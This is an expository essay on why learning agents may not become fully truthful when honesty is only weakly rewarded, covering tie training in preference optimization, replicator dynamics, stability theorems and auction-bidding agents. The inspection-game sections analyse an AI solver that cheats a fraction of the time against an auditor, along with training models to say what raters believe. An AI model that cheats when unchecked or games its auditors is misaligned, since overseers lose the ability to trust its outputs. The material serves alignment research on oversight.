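Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a task with many tied answers, ParityMNIST, their variant of the MNIST collection of handwritten digit images. The network takes an image and outputs a digit, which is correct if it and the digit in the image are both even or both odd. For an image of a 4, any of the five even digits is correct.

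They first trained a small network on 500 of these images, with labels drawn evenly from the correct ones, and 500 clothing images from FashionMNIST. Then they trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Some runs used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct parity, and others used supervised fine-tuning on labels the researchers chose. One set labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

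If a network splits its answers evenly among five correct labels, switching to a single label is a large change, with a KL divergence of log 5 (about 1.6), while keeping the even split has a divergence of zero. Reinforcement learning ended closer to the starting network than fine-tuning on these arbitrary labels did, and it forgot less. Across the methods, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, measured in the opposite direction (from the starting policy to the final one), explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

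Another network, fine-tuned on labels calculated to be perfectly accurate and as close as possible to the starting network's own answers, forgot even less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning. This counts against a strict reading of the theorem, under which reinforcement learning should already have found the nearest accurate policy. The result fits better with a tendency for reinforcement learning to stay fairly close to the starting network.

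The same pattern appears in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, using GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. The model's scores on unrelated tests hardly changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning to similar accuracy on the new task lowered them substantially.

To find the cause, they compared four training objectives on the chemistry questions. The result depended mainly on whether the model learned from its own current answers, and lowering the probability of wrong answers made little difference. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty changed little in most of their comparisons, and models forgot much less under supervised fine-tuning when the current model generated new training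 answers at the start of each epoch.

These experiments measured retained skills, so they are only indirect evidence about truthfulness. But Chen and colleagues' tests for forgetting included two sets of safety prompts, and the reward for the new task did not score safe behaviour. A developer therefore has some reason to expect a model's honesty to survive later training on a task whose reward ignores honesty. By the same reasoning, a model that habitually bluffs before that training will probably keep bluffing.

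### A preference for spread-out policies

Some methods keep the probabilities of tied actions more even than plain policy gradients do. An actor-critic method combines a policy (the actor) with a second model (the critic) that estimates the future reward from each action. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) analyses a simple version with a softmax policy and no explicit bonus for variety.

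In each round, this method adds a multiple of the critic's estimate to each action's score, regardless of the action's current probability. So if the critic is accurate, the ratio between the probabilities of tied actions doesn't change, as under multiplicative weights.

Hu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy never strays further than a fixed KL divergence from the optimal policy that divides its choices evenly among the best actions. The limit is

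log k + 1/(1 − γ)²,

where k is the number of actions and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The proof needs an environment whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of the features.

The guarantee rules out complete collapse onto one action but allows very uneven policies. With two tied actions, a single situation and γ = 0, the limit is about 1.69, and a policy that picks one action 99% of the time still satisfies it. Raising γ to 0.9 raises the limit to about 101, and the rarer action could then have a probability as low as 10⁻⁸⁸.

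This is also probably not a separate force. The method starts with all scores at zero, so its initial policy is already evenly divided. Given an exact critic, the same update would leave an 80–20 split unchanged. An even split also does little to make the policy truthful. If one truthful answer ties with nine untruthful ones, an even policy is truthful 10% of the time.

### Features that coincide in training

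Closeness to the starting policy concerns only behaviour on the kind of input that training covers. Two policies can behave identically on those inputs but differ on others, as in the two-weight model when x₂ changed sign.

In a well-known 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still went right. This kind of failure, in which an agent stays competent but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, is now called goal misgeneralization.

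Truthfulness can tie with another strategy in the same way. If raters know the answer to every question in training, "say what is true" and "say what the rater believes" earn the same reward, and the two differ only on questions the raters get wrong.

In CoinRun, the two goals coincided perfectly during training. Later work on preference training suggests that adding a few exceptions to the training data may not be enough to fix the problem. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. DPO makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, measured against a reference model. The margin is the resulting difference between the model's implied rewards for the two responses.

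The paper divides the features of a response into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which merely accompany quality in the training data. If the model's preferences are linear in these features and the margins stay small, training on unlimited data leads to weights θ (measured as changes from the reference model) that satisfy

Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Here μ is the average difference in features between the winner and the loser, and Σ is the matrix of average products of those differences.

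Suppose two features, accuracy and length, each differ by +1 or −1 within a pair, and β = 1. The more accurate response wins 60% of the time, and so does the longer one, independently. Then both entries of μ are 0.2, the off-diagonal entries of Σ are 0.04, and both weights are about 0.385. The model is therefore indifferent between a short accurate response and a long inaccurate one. Collecting more pairs of the same kind won't change that, because the equation already assumes unlimited data.

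Moya and colleagues state in their theorem that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if the spurious feature either differs on average between winners and losers or correlates with the causal features. But there is an important exception. Suppose raters respond only to accuracy, choosing the more accurate response 60% of the time, and that response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. The longer response then wins 56% of the time, but the weight on length is proportional to 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0, because length carries no information about the rating beyond what accuracy provides.

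A model therefore learns to rely on length when length provides extra information, for instance because raters like long answers or because length tracks a part of quality that the model can't observe. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) summarizes the theorem too broadly, as covering every feature that correlates with true value in training.

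### Weakening spurious features with deliberate ties

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy, which adds pairs of equally good responses to the preference data. Either a coin flip picks the winner of each pair, or the pair appears twice, with each response winning once. The loss function stays the same.

This works because a confident wrong guess raises the loss more than a confident right one lowers it. With a margin of m, the average loss over the two labels is −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). This is 0.69 at m = 0 and 1.13 at m = 2. At m = 2, the gradient that increases the margin when the label matches the model's preference has size 0.12, while the gradient that decreases it when the label doesn't match has size 0.88. The margin therefore shrinks towards zero, and if the two responses differ only in spurious features, it can only shrink if the model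 gives those features less weight.

Under some further conditions, the paper proves that ties shrink the spurious weights to at most the following fraction of their former size:

αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²),

where α is now the share of ordinary pairs, and λ₀ and σ² are the average squared spurious differences in ordinary pairs and in ties. In the example with accuracy and length, with ties that differ by 1 in length, the weights become:

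| Share of ties | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| 25% | 0.388 | 0.288 |
| 50% | 0.392 | 0.192 |

The model now prefers the short accurate response to the long inaccurate one. This would take fewer tied pairs if the responses in each pair differed more in length.

The language-model experiment used invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating were among the features that determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby almost perfectly tracked quality in training. Thornley and colleagues report the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, when that correlation stayed, disappeared or reversed:

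| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, small spurious differences | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, large spurious differences | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties also trained on more data, because the ties were added to the ordinary pairs, but the amount of data alone is unlikely to explain the gain. In a separate test with a small neural network, accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. Accuracy reached about 70% when a quarter of the data consisted of ties.

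A tie is only useful if the model currently treats the two responses differently. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie's effect on the model grows with this difference, called the margin, and vanishes when the margin is zero, so the method selects the ties with the largest margins. On a new version of the hotel task, the Llama model started at 30.5% accuracy under the reversed correlation. Accuracy rose to 74.6% when 500 random ties were added to its 5,000 ordinary pairs, to 92.1% with 500 selected ties instead, and to 95.3% with all 2,000 available ties.

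The loss of accuracy under the original correlation varied. In a second task, the preferred response was always the safe one and usually contained more copies of a particular emoji. Training with all the ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation to 75.5%, but lowered it under the original correlation from 96.1% to 92.6%.

Better accuracy also doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a spurious feature. When tie training started from a hotel model that had already finished preference training, instead of from the original model, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose to 80.2%. But the average squared margin between hotels that should have tied also rose, from 27.38 before any tie training to 32.75.

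For truthfulness, the most worrying limit of tie training is its reliance on a rater's judgement of which responses are equally good. Tie training makes a model indifferent to whatever distinguishes the paired responses. If a rater can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one and marks them as tied, training weakens the model's preference for truth. A reader commented on the LessWrong copy of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that developers can observe only whether a response looks good after careful inspection, not whether it is good. According to the reply, tie training cannot improve on that careful judgement, but it can still reduce reliance on what merely looks good at a glance.

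It is less clear how well the method handles spurious features that nobody has identified. Thornley and colleagues expect a varied set of ties to weaken many of them by default, which would be a major advantage over pairs built to counter one known feature at a time. But all the experiments used ties built around known features, and *Selective Tie Learning* lists how to construct useful ties for unknown ones as an open question.

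Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no corresponding theorem yet. In that setting, equal rewards do not even out a model's existing preference between two answers, whereas a tie with balanced labels does in preference training.

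## Why non-strict equilibria are unstable when every player learns

In the last two sections, a single policy learned from fixed rewards. When several agents learn at once, each agent's incentives depend on what the others currently do, so learning can create or remove ties.

Economists encountered this problem in evolutionary game theory, which studies large populations that play a game repeatedly. The usual model is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Multiplicative weights follows the same equation when its steps are very small, so a population share can also represent one learner's probability of choosing an action.

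### How a weakly dominated strategy survives

A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. In a second-price auction, for example, truthful bidding weakly dominates underbidding. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) uses a reduced version of the ultimatum game to explain why a learner may never abandon a weakly dominated strategy, even though it seems that any learner eventually should.

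A proposer makes a high or a low offer. The responder always accepts a high offer but can refuse a low one.

| | Responder would accept a low offer | Responder would refuse a low offer |
|---|---|---|
| High offer | Proposer 2, responder 2 | Proposer 2, responder 2 |
| Low offer | Proposer 3, responder 1 | Proposer 0, responder 0 |

Refusing low offers is weakly dominated because it gives up a payoff of 1 when the offer is low and makes no difference when it is high. The game has one strict equilibrium, in which proposers offer low and responders accept. It also has a continuum of other equilibria, in which every proposer offers high and at least a third of responders would refuse a low offer. A low offer then earns at most 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average, so no proposer gains by making one.

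Let x be the share of proposers who offer high and y the share of responders who would accept a low offer. The replicator dynamics are

x′ = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) and y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

The factor 1 − x in the second equation is the share of low offers. Low offers are the only ones from which responders learn to accept, so this learning stops when proposers stop making low offers.

Suppose half the proposers offer high at first and 30% of responders would accept a low offer. A low offer earns 0.9 on average and a high one earns 2, so proposers move towards high offers. Acceptance spreads too, but too slowly for low offers to earn more than high ones. The quantity y²(1 − y)/x stays constant along every path of these equations, and here it starts at 0.126. When x reaches 1, y is about 0.50, so half of the responders would still reject a low offer, which is weakly dominated. If 50% of responders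 had accepted at the start, the constant would have been 0.25. It can be at most 4/27, or about 0.148, at an equilibrium with only high offers, so play would have ended at the strict equilibrium instead.

### Drift along a set of equilibria

Actual learners make mistakes, and an occasional low offer by mistake gives responders a reason to accept again. Gale and colleagues therefore add noise that pushes each population towards an even split, with strength δ_P for proposers and δ_R for responders:

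x′ = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) + δ_P(½ − x) and y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − x) + δ_R(½ − y).

When nearly everyone offers high, mistakes keep the share of low offers at about δ_P/(2(2 − 3y)). These offers push responders towards acceptance, while the responders' own noise pushes them back towards one half. The two forces balance when

δ_R/δ_P = y(1 − y) / ((2 − 3y)(2y − 1)).

This equation has a solution between one half and two thirds only if the ratio of the noise levels is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders are ten times as noisy as proposers, play can settle at a point where about 53% of responders would accept a low offer. A low offer then earns about 1.6, so proposers keep making high offers. Making both noise levels a thousand times smaller doesn't change this result, because the pressure to accept low offers shrinks along with the proposers' mistakes.

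The same researchers also ran the noisy dynamics on a larger game, in which the players divide 40 units and the responder chooses a minimum acceptable offer. Standard theory predicts an offer of 1. They started with every strategy equally common and continued until play stopped changing.

| Responders' noise relative to proposers' | Most common final offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
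| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth | 1 |

They expect responders to be noisier than proposers because people take less care over decisions with little at stake, and a responder who receives tiny offers has little to lose. When they let noise rise as stakes fell, the final offer was 9 at all 16 settings they report.

These results depend on the direction of the noise. If an accepted low offer paid the proposer 5 instead of 3, it would earn 2.5 on average when half the responders accept, and play would reach the strict equilibrium at any noise level. The argument also fails for agents who switch immediately to the best reply, however small its advantage, and these are the agents contract theorists have in mind when they dismiss ties as harmless.

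Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, generalize the idea. Equilibria that differ only in what players would do in situations that never arise form connected sets, and every point in such a set is a resting point of the learning process. Payoffs alone do not hold play at any one point, so small disturbances, called drift, can determine where it moves. They argue that a model of learning should include drift explicitly, and they give a condition under which drift creates a stable state near such a set.

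A designer who relies on other agents' mistakes to keep an agent truthful therefore needs those mistakes to be frequent compared with the agent's own drift.

### The strict-equilibrium theorem

*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) examines which equilibria attract learning algorithms that see only noisy payoffs. It studies "follow the regularized leader", a family of no-regret methods. Each player keeps a running score for every action and, after each round, adds the learning rate times an estimate of what that action would have earned. The player then chooses the probabilities that maximize the average score minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. With an entropy penalty, this method is multiplicative weights.

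An equilibrium is stochastically asymptotically stable if play that starts close enough to it will, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, stay close and converge to it. The paper's main result is that an equilibrium has this property if and only if it is strict.

A strict equilibrium attracts play because any player who deviates from it gets a lower payoff. If the loss is at least m whenever the other players are near the equilibrium, the gap between the scores of the equilibrium action and any other action grows by about m times the learning rate in each round. Errors in the payoff estimates also accumulate, but with suitable learning rates they stay small compared with this gap.

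In a mixed equilibrium, a player who randomizes must expect the same payoff from every action it uses, so no such gap develops. But once the opponents have chosen their actions in a given round, the player's options usually earn different amounts. Each round therefore shifts the player's probabilities, and nothing pulls them back on average. The proof shows that play has a fixed chance of leaving a neighbourhood of the equilibrium narrower than one such shift, but not how far play goes afterwards.

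The theorem rests on fairly weak assumptions about the feedback. For strict equilibria, the average error in the payoff estimates must shrink to zero, and the sum over rounds of that error times the learning rate must be finite. The sum over rounds of the squared learning rate times the mean squared size of the estimates must also be finite. For mixed equilibria to be unstable, at least one player must have some chance of receiving different estimates for two of the actions it mixes between.

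These conditions cover players who learn after each round what every action would have earned, and also players who see only the reward for the action they took. The second kind of player can divide that reward by the probability of taking the action, which gives an estimate that is correct on average. They must also keep trying every action occasionally. For example, the learning rate could fall as n^(−0.7) and the exploration rate as n^(−0.35), where n is the round number. The same equilibria are stable for both kinds of player, even though the second kind has less information.

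The theorem leaves a gap for truthful mechanisms, because its instability proof covers only mixed equilibria and a weakly truthful equilibrium is usually pure. Nobody randomizes, and the truthful action ties with one that nobody uses. The theorem's "if and only if" holds for generic games, which have no such ties. Payoffs drawn at random would almost never produce one, but the rules of a second-price auction produce them by design, since every losing bid earns exactly zero.

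An equilibrium can also fail this test of stability even if learning doesn't move players away from it. For example, a bidder that always loses under multiplicative weights stays exactly as truthful as it was at the start, so its policy moves neither toward truthful bidding nor away from it.

If both tied actions earn 1 and the learner sees only its own reward, the estimates are noisy and the policy drifts. If the learning rates shrink as the theorem requires, the total drift is finite, and the policy settles on a mixture determined by chance.

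The result is also local, so a designer cannot use it to predict which of several strict equilibria play will reach, or whether play will reach one at all. And it assumes a separate score for every action, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for many actions and situations.

### When play stays within a tied set

Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, close the gap by studying sets of strategies instead of single points. Each set contains some collection of actions for each player, together with every mixture of those actions. The set is closed under better replies if any player who moves from it to a strategy outside it gets a strictly lower payoff.

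They prove that such a set is stochastically asymptotically stable if and only if it is closed under better replies. Their proof requires a penalty, such as the entropy penalty, that keeps every action's probability above zero. The bias in the payoff estimates must fade over time, but the random errors may grow, as long as they grow more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds. The learning rate can be constant.

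A single pure combination of actions is closed under better replies only if it is a strict equilibrium. An equilibrium in which truthfulness is only weakly optimal is not strict, so it is not both stable and attracting, even when no player randomizes.

The theorem also covers a harmless kind of tie. Suppose an agent can give a short accurate answer, a long accurate answer or a wrong one, and whatever the other agents do, both accurate answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The two accurate answers form a closed set, and learning soon makes the wrong answer rare. The mix of short and long answers could end up anywhere, but a designer who only wants accuracy does not mind. As in a non-bossy mechanism, the tie is harmless because the tied choices lead to outcomes that the designer values equally.

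A second-price auction lacks this protection. Suppose two bidders with values 1 and 0.5 choose among bids from 0 to 1.25 in steps of 0.25, and both start by bidding truthfully. The higher-value bidder can raise her bid to 1.25 without changing her payoff, and the lower-value bidder can then raise his to 1 without changing his. Against a bid of 1, the higher-value bidder earns zero whatever she does, so she can bid 0. Against a bid of 0, every positive bid earns the lower-value bidder the same payoff. The smallest closed set that contains truthful bidding therefore includes every combination of bids, so the theorem doesn't rule out any of them.

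Play can still settle in a set that fails the test. In the reduced ultimatum game, the set of high offers with any response is not closed, because a low offer does better against responders who all accept. Yet play that began with 30% acceptance ended in that set and stayed there. The set is unstable under the theorem because some starting points near it, those where most responders already accept, lead away from it. The designer therefore cannot count on the set as a whole to hold play, but learning may still fail to remove a weakly dominated behaviour.

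### An inspection game

Some pairs of agents have no strict equilibrium. Consider a solver that can answer honestly or cheat, and an auditor that can check the answer or accept it unchecked. The solver gains 1 if it cheats unchecked, loses 3 if it is caught, and gets 0 if it is honest. Each check lowers the auditor's payoff by 1, and catching the solver cheating raises it by 4.

| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
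|---|---|---|
| Solver cheats | Solver −3, auditor 3 | Solver 1, auditor 0 |
| Solver is honest | Solver 0, auditor −1 | Solver 0, auditor 0 |

In every cell of the payoff table, one player can gain by switching strategies. If the solver is honest, the auditor saves money by not checking, but if the auditor never checks, the solver gains by cheating. Cheating then makes checking worthwhile for the auditor, and checking makes honesty the better choice for the solver.

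Let c be the probability of cheating and a the probability of a check. Cheating earns the solver (1 − a) − 3a = 1 − 4a on average, which equals the honest payoff of 0 when a = 1/4. Checking earns the auditor 4c − 1 on average, which is 0 when c = 1/4. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the solver cheats with probability 1/4, the auditor checks with probability 1/4, and each is indifferent between its two actions.

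Each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. If the solver's loss from being caught rises from 3 to 9, the auditor checks only 10% of the time and the solver still cheats 25% of the time. To reduce cheating to 10%, the designer has to raise the auditor's reward for a catch from 4 to 10.

Learners do not settle at this equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamics,

c′ = c(1 − c)(1 − 4a) and a′ = a(1 − a)(4c − 1),

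and the product c(1 − c)³ × a(1 − a)³ never changes, so play goes round the equilibrium in a closed loop. Suppose cheating starts at 50% and checking at 25%. Checking rises because it pays, cheating then falls, checking falls because there is little left to catch, and cheating returns. Both probabilities swing between about 8% and 50%.

Over a full cycle, the cheating rate averages exactly 25%. A developer who looks only at averages would think the system had reached its equilibrium, but the trained model could cheat 8% or 50% of the time, depending on when training stopped.

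Ordinary multiplicative weights takes steps of finite size, so the loops grow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and exact average payoffs, a cycle near the equilibrium takes about 84 rounds, and the log-odds distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 250 rounds. Sets closed under better replies don't help either, because the only one in this game contains every strategy.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

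In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose training language models in a game of this kind. They draw on the economics of crime, where an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the penalty. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, and do not assume that a model reasons about its rewards.

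In their basic model, the equilibrium probabilities are

honest answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm),

audits = (gain from cheating) / (reward for an honest answer − reward for a caught one).

The game above is a special case of the model by Agarwal and colleagues. A solver in their model keeps its gain of 1 even when caught, so a net loss of 3 corresponds to a reward of −4. The formulas then give (4 − 1)/(4 + 0) = 3/4 and 1/(0 + 4) = 1/4. A designer can place this equilibrium anywhere by choosing the rewards, but Agarwal and colleagues note that it does not in general attract learners.

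One proposal is to keep changing the rewards during training. The goal is an honest solver and an auditor that rarely intervenes. This state is not an equilibrium under any fixed rewards of this kind if cheating brings some gain. But because models change gradually, a controller might hold them near it by adjusting the rewards whenever they start to move away.

They tested this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct 7B, one as the solver and one as the auditor. The solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor either writes a test it expects the program to fail or lets the program pass. Each of the 80 training rounds updates the solver by GRPO while the auditor stays fixed, then updates the auditor while the solver stays fixed.

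After each round, a controller picks one of eight reward schemes for the next, favouring schemes that have worked well and sometimes trying uncertain ones. It judges them by a separate measure of what the developer wants:

| Outcome | Value to the developer |
|---|---|
| Correct program, not flagged | 1 |
| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, flagged | −0.3 |
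| Wrong program, missed | −1 |

The paper counts every wrong program that the solver submits as a hallucination. On held-out problems, the share of all samples with a hallucination started at 61.9%. By the end of training it was:

| Training method | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards for correctness | 60.8% |
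| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The adaptive method cut hallucinations by 52% relative to the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a different set of programming tasks, its hallucination rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% with fixed rewards for correctness.

Some of this improvement came from abstaining more often. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver solved fewer tasks overall than the one with fixed correctness rewards, and it scored worse than the untrained model on the developer's own measure. But the programs it submitted were correct more often than those of the other systems, so abstaining does not explain all of the improvement.

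The evidence that changing rewards were the cause is weaker. Each method had only one training run, and the main comparison included only two fixed reward schemes, so another fixed scheme might have done as well. It is also unclear from the hallucination rates whether the fixed-reward systems were cycling, as expected from the inspection game, or stayed near where they began.

A designer can instead create a strict equilibrium by paying the auditor slightly more than each check costs, regardless of what the check finds. The auditor then always checks, and the solver loses by cheating. But the designer has to pay for a check on every answer, which is the expense that occasional audits were meant to avoid.

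### What people do under weak incentives

People also learn by trial, so experiments with people can test the predictions above. Gale and colleagues compare the ultimatum game with Best Shot, in which two players decide how much to contribute to a shared good. In laboratory experiments by Prasnikar and Roth, play came close to the standard prediction in Best Shot but not in the ultimatum game.

Gale and colleagues attribute the difference between Best Shot and the ultimatum game to the size of the tied set, whereas a common explanation is that fairness matters more in the ultimatum game. In their reduced version of Best Shot, a first player gets 0.4 by contributing and 3.7 if the second player contributes instead. The alternative equilibria therefore survive only if the second player would contribute at most 11% of the time. In the reduced ultimatum game, the corresponding limit on acceptance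 is 67%. Far fewer starting points lead to the tied set in Best Shot, and noise that pushes players towards choosing each action equally often moves them out of it.

*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2006) tests truthful mechanisms more directly by comparing a secure mechanism with one that is not secure. Saijo and colleagues call a mechanism secure if truth-telling is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium leads to the intended outcome.

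The insecure mechanism was the pivotal mechanism, a relative of the second-price auction that is used for public projects. Suppose two people value a project at 5 and −3, and it goes ahead if their reports sum to more than zero. A person whose report changes the decision pays the other's reported loss from the change. Truth-telling is dominant, but if the second person reports truthfully, the first gets the same result from any report above 3. The mechanism also has bad equilibria. If the first person reports −1 and the second reports −8, the project is rejected, and the first could get it approved only by paying 8, which is more than the 5 it is worth to her.

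The secure mechanism was a Groves mechanism for single-peaked preferences, where each person has an ideal level of the public good and likes other levels less the further they are from that ideal. Suppose, for example, that each person's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, the mechanism provides the average of two reported ideals, and each person's payment reflects the other's reported loss. Misstating one's ideal by d then lowers one's payoff by d²/2, whatever the other person reports. Truth-telling is strictly better than any other report, so no other equilibrium exists.

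In the experiment, pairs of participants chose from payoff tables without being told the underlying rules, so a complicated rule was less likely to confuse them. Cason and colleagues found that participants made the truthful, dominant-strategy choice clearly more often under the secure mechanism. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, states bluntly that of the two mechanisms, only the secure one worked.

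In the illustration, the secure mechanism both removes the bad equilibria and makes every misreport lower the player's payoff. Either change might help people find the truthful choice, and the experiment does not separate their effects. It does count against the assumption that agents with nothing to gain from a lie will reliably tell the truth, even when those agents are people, who may value honesty for its own sake. Saijo reports that secure mechanisms hardly exist, and that among Groves mechanisms only a special type is secure.

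## Bidding agents that stop short of truthful bids in second-price auctions

The stability theorem of Boone and Mertikopoulos does not determine the outcome of learning in a second-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, with two bidders whose values are fixed, the losing bidder does not become fully truthful, however long training lasts.

The setting resembles online advertising. Two advertisers each tell a software agent what an ad slot is worth, and the agents bid for them in a long series of auctions. Both agents use multiplicative weights over a grid of possible bids, starting with equal weight on every bid. After every auction, each agent learns what each of its possible bids would have earned. Neither agent may bid above the value its advertiser reported.

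When the agents' values are 1 and 0.5, the high-value agent soon wins every auction, and its bids spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The low-value agent's bids cover the whole range from 0 to 0.5, with higher bids somewhat more common, so the average price is about 0.27 rather than the 0.25 that evenly spread bids would give. Neither agent learns to bid exactly its value, but only the low-value agent's underbidding reduces the seller's revenue, because the losing bid sets the price.

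Kolumbus and Nisan saw the same pattern in simulations of follow the perturbed leader, a no-regret method that adds random noise to each action's total past payoff and picks the action with the highest sum. The pattern also appeared in the generalized second-price auction, which search engines use to sell several ad slots at once.

### How the incentive fades

At the start, both agents bid almost at random. The low-value agent's truthful bid of 0.5 sometimes wins at a profit when a lower bid would have lost, so it gains weight. But whenever the high-value agent loses to a bid of 0.5 or less, it misses a profit of at least 0.5, so it soon learns not to bid low. From then on, the low-value agent loses whatever it bids, so all its bids earn zero and multiplicative weights leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

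A smaller auction lets us calculate where this ends. Suppose the high-value agent can bid only 1 or 0.25, and the low-value agent only 0.5 or 0. Let q be the probability that the high-value agent underbids and p the probability that the low-value agent is truthful. The high-value agent gains 0.5 by bidding 1 instead of 0.25, but only if its rival bids 0.5, so its average gain from truthfulness is 0.5p. The low-value agent gains 0.25 by bidding 0.5 instead of 0, but only if its rival bids 0.25, so its average gain from truthfulness is 0.25q.

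If both agents have the same small learning rate, (1 − q)(1 − p)² stays constant during training, where q is the probability that the high-value agent underbids and p is the probability that the low-value agent bids truthfully. It equals 1/8 when both agents start at even odds. Once the high-value agent stops underbidding, q is zero, so (1 − p)² = 1/8 and p stays at about 0.65 however long training continues.

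The learning rate doesn't appear in that answer because its two effects cancel. When both agents learn more slowly, the high-value agent underbids in more auctions, which increases the total advantage of bidding truthfully, but the low-value agent responds less to each unit of that advantage.

| Learning rate η | Auctions in which the high-value agent underbids | Total advantage of truthfulness to the low-value agent | Advantage × η | Final share of truthful bids |
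|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 6 | 0.60 | 65% |
| 0.01 | 241 | 60 | 0.60 | 65% |
| 0.001 | 2,414 | 603 | 0.60 | 65% |

The odds of a truthful bid against a false one therefore grow by a factor of e^0.60, or about 1.8, at every learning rate.

In this auction, the advantage of truthful bidding shrinks exponentially from round to round, so its total stays bounded however many rounds are played. This is worse for the designer than a small but constant advantage, which would add up over enough rounds for the agent to learn to bid truthfully.

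### Why users gain by misleading their own agents

Kolumbus and Nisan show that an advertiser in a second-price auction can gain by lying to the agent that bids on its behalf, even though a bidder has no reason to lie to the auctioneer.

Suppose one advertiser values the slot at 0.4 and the other at 0.5, and both report these values to their agents. The first advertiser's agent then loses almost every auction. If the first advertiser reports a value of 1 instead, the auction becomes the one described above, and its agent wins almost every time at an average price of about 0.27. The first advertiser makes a profit of about 0.13 per auction, and the slot goes to the advertiser who values it less.

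A larger exaggeration works better. An agent with a very high declared value rarely bids low enough to lose, even at the start, so its rival has fewer chances to learn that higher bids are profitable. The price then stays closer to half of the rival's declared value. Exaggerating stops being profitable when the rival also declares a high enough value. If the price were exactly half of the rival's declaration, an advertiser with a true value of 0.4 would profit against any declaration below 0.8. The actual limit is somewhat lower because learned bids tend to exceed half of the declared value.

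Users can also exploit the tie with side payments. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) model users who can instruct their agents to pay one another depending on how they bid. They prove that users of no-regret agents in a second-price auction have an incentive to make such payments, and that the seller's revenue can shrink towards zero in equilibrium.

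The tie makes such collusion cheap. Once the high-value agent always bids above 0.5, a payment of 0.01 for each bid of 0 makes 0 the low-value agent's only best bid. The winner's total cost per auction then falls from about 0.27 to 0.01. A designer who plans to break ties in favour of truthful bids with small payments should expect that other participants can use the same method to favour untruthful bids.

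### Other truthful auctions and unequal learning rates

Aggarwal and colleagues extend the result to all deterministic, truthful, single-item auctions in which bidders never receive money. Every such auction sets each bidder a threshold price that depends only on the other bids. A bidder who meets the threshold wins and pays that price, while one who falls short loses and pays nothing. Given the other bids, all of a bidder's winning bids therefore earn the same payoff, as do all its losing bids.

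The theorem concerns two multiplicative-weights bidders with fixed values, one of whom would win at a profit if both bid truthfully. If the runner-up does not learn much faster than the winner, the runner-up's bids stay spread over the whole range up to its value. This holds with probability at least 99% when the number of auctions is large enough.

The proof splits the auctions into blocks whose length is proportional to 1/η_W, where η_W is the winner's learning rate. The winner's chance of bidding too low falls by at least a constant factor in each block, so the winner makes on the order of 1/η_W such bids in total. The runner-up's accumulated advantage from truthfulness is of the same order. The runner-up's final odds depend on this advantage multiplied by its own learning rate, η_R, and therefore on η_R/η_W.

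If that ratio grows without limit as the number of auctions increases, the runner-up instead converges to truthful bidding. This also requires that the winner have some low bid against which the runner-up would win by bidding its value but lose by bidding one step less. Second-price auctions generally meet this condition.

In the two-bid auction above, the final probability of a false bid is (1/2)^(1 + r/2), where r is the runner-up's learning rate divided by the winner's.

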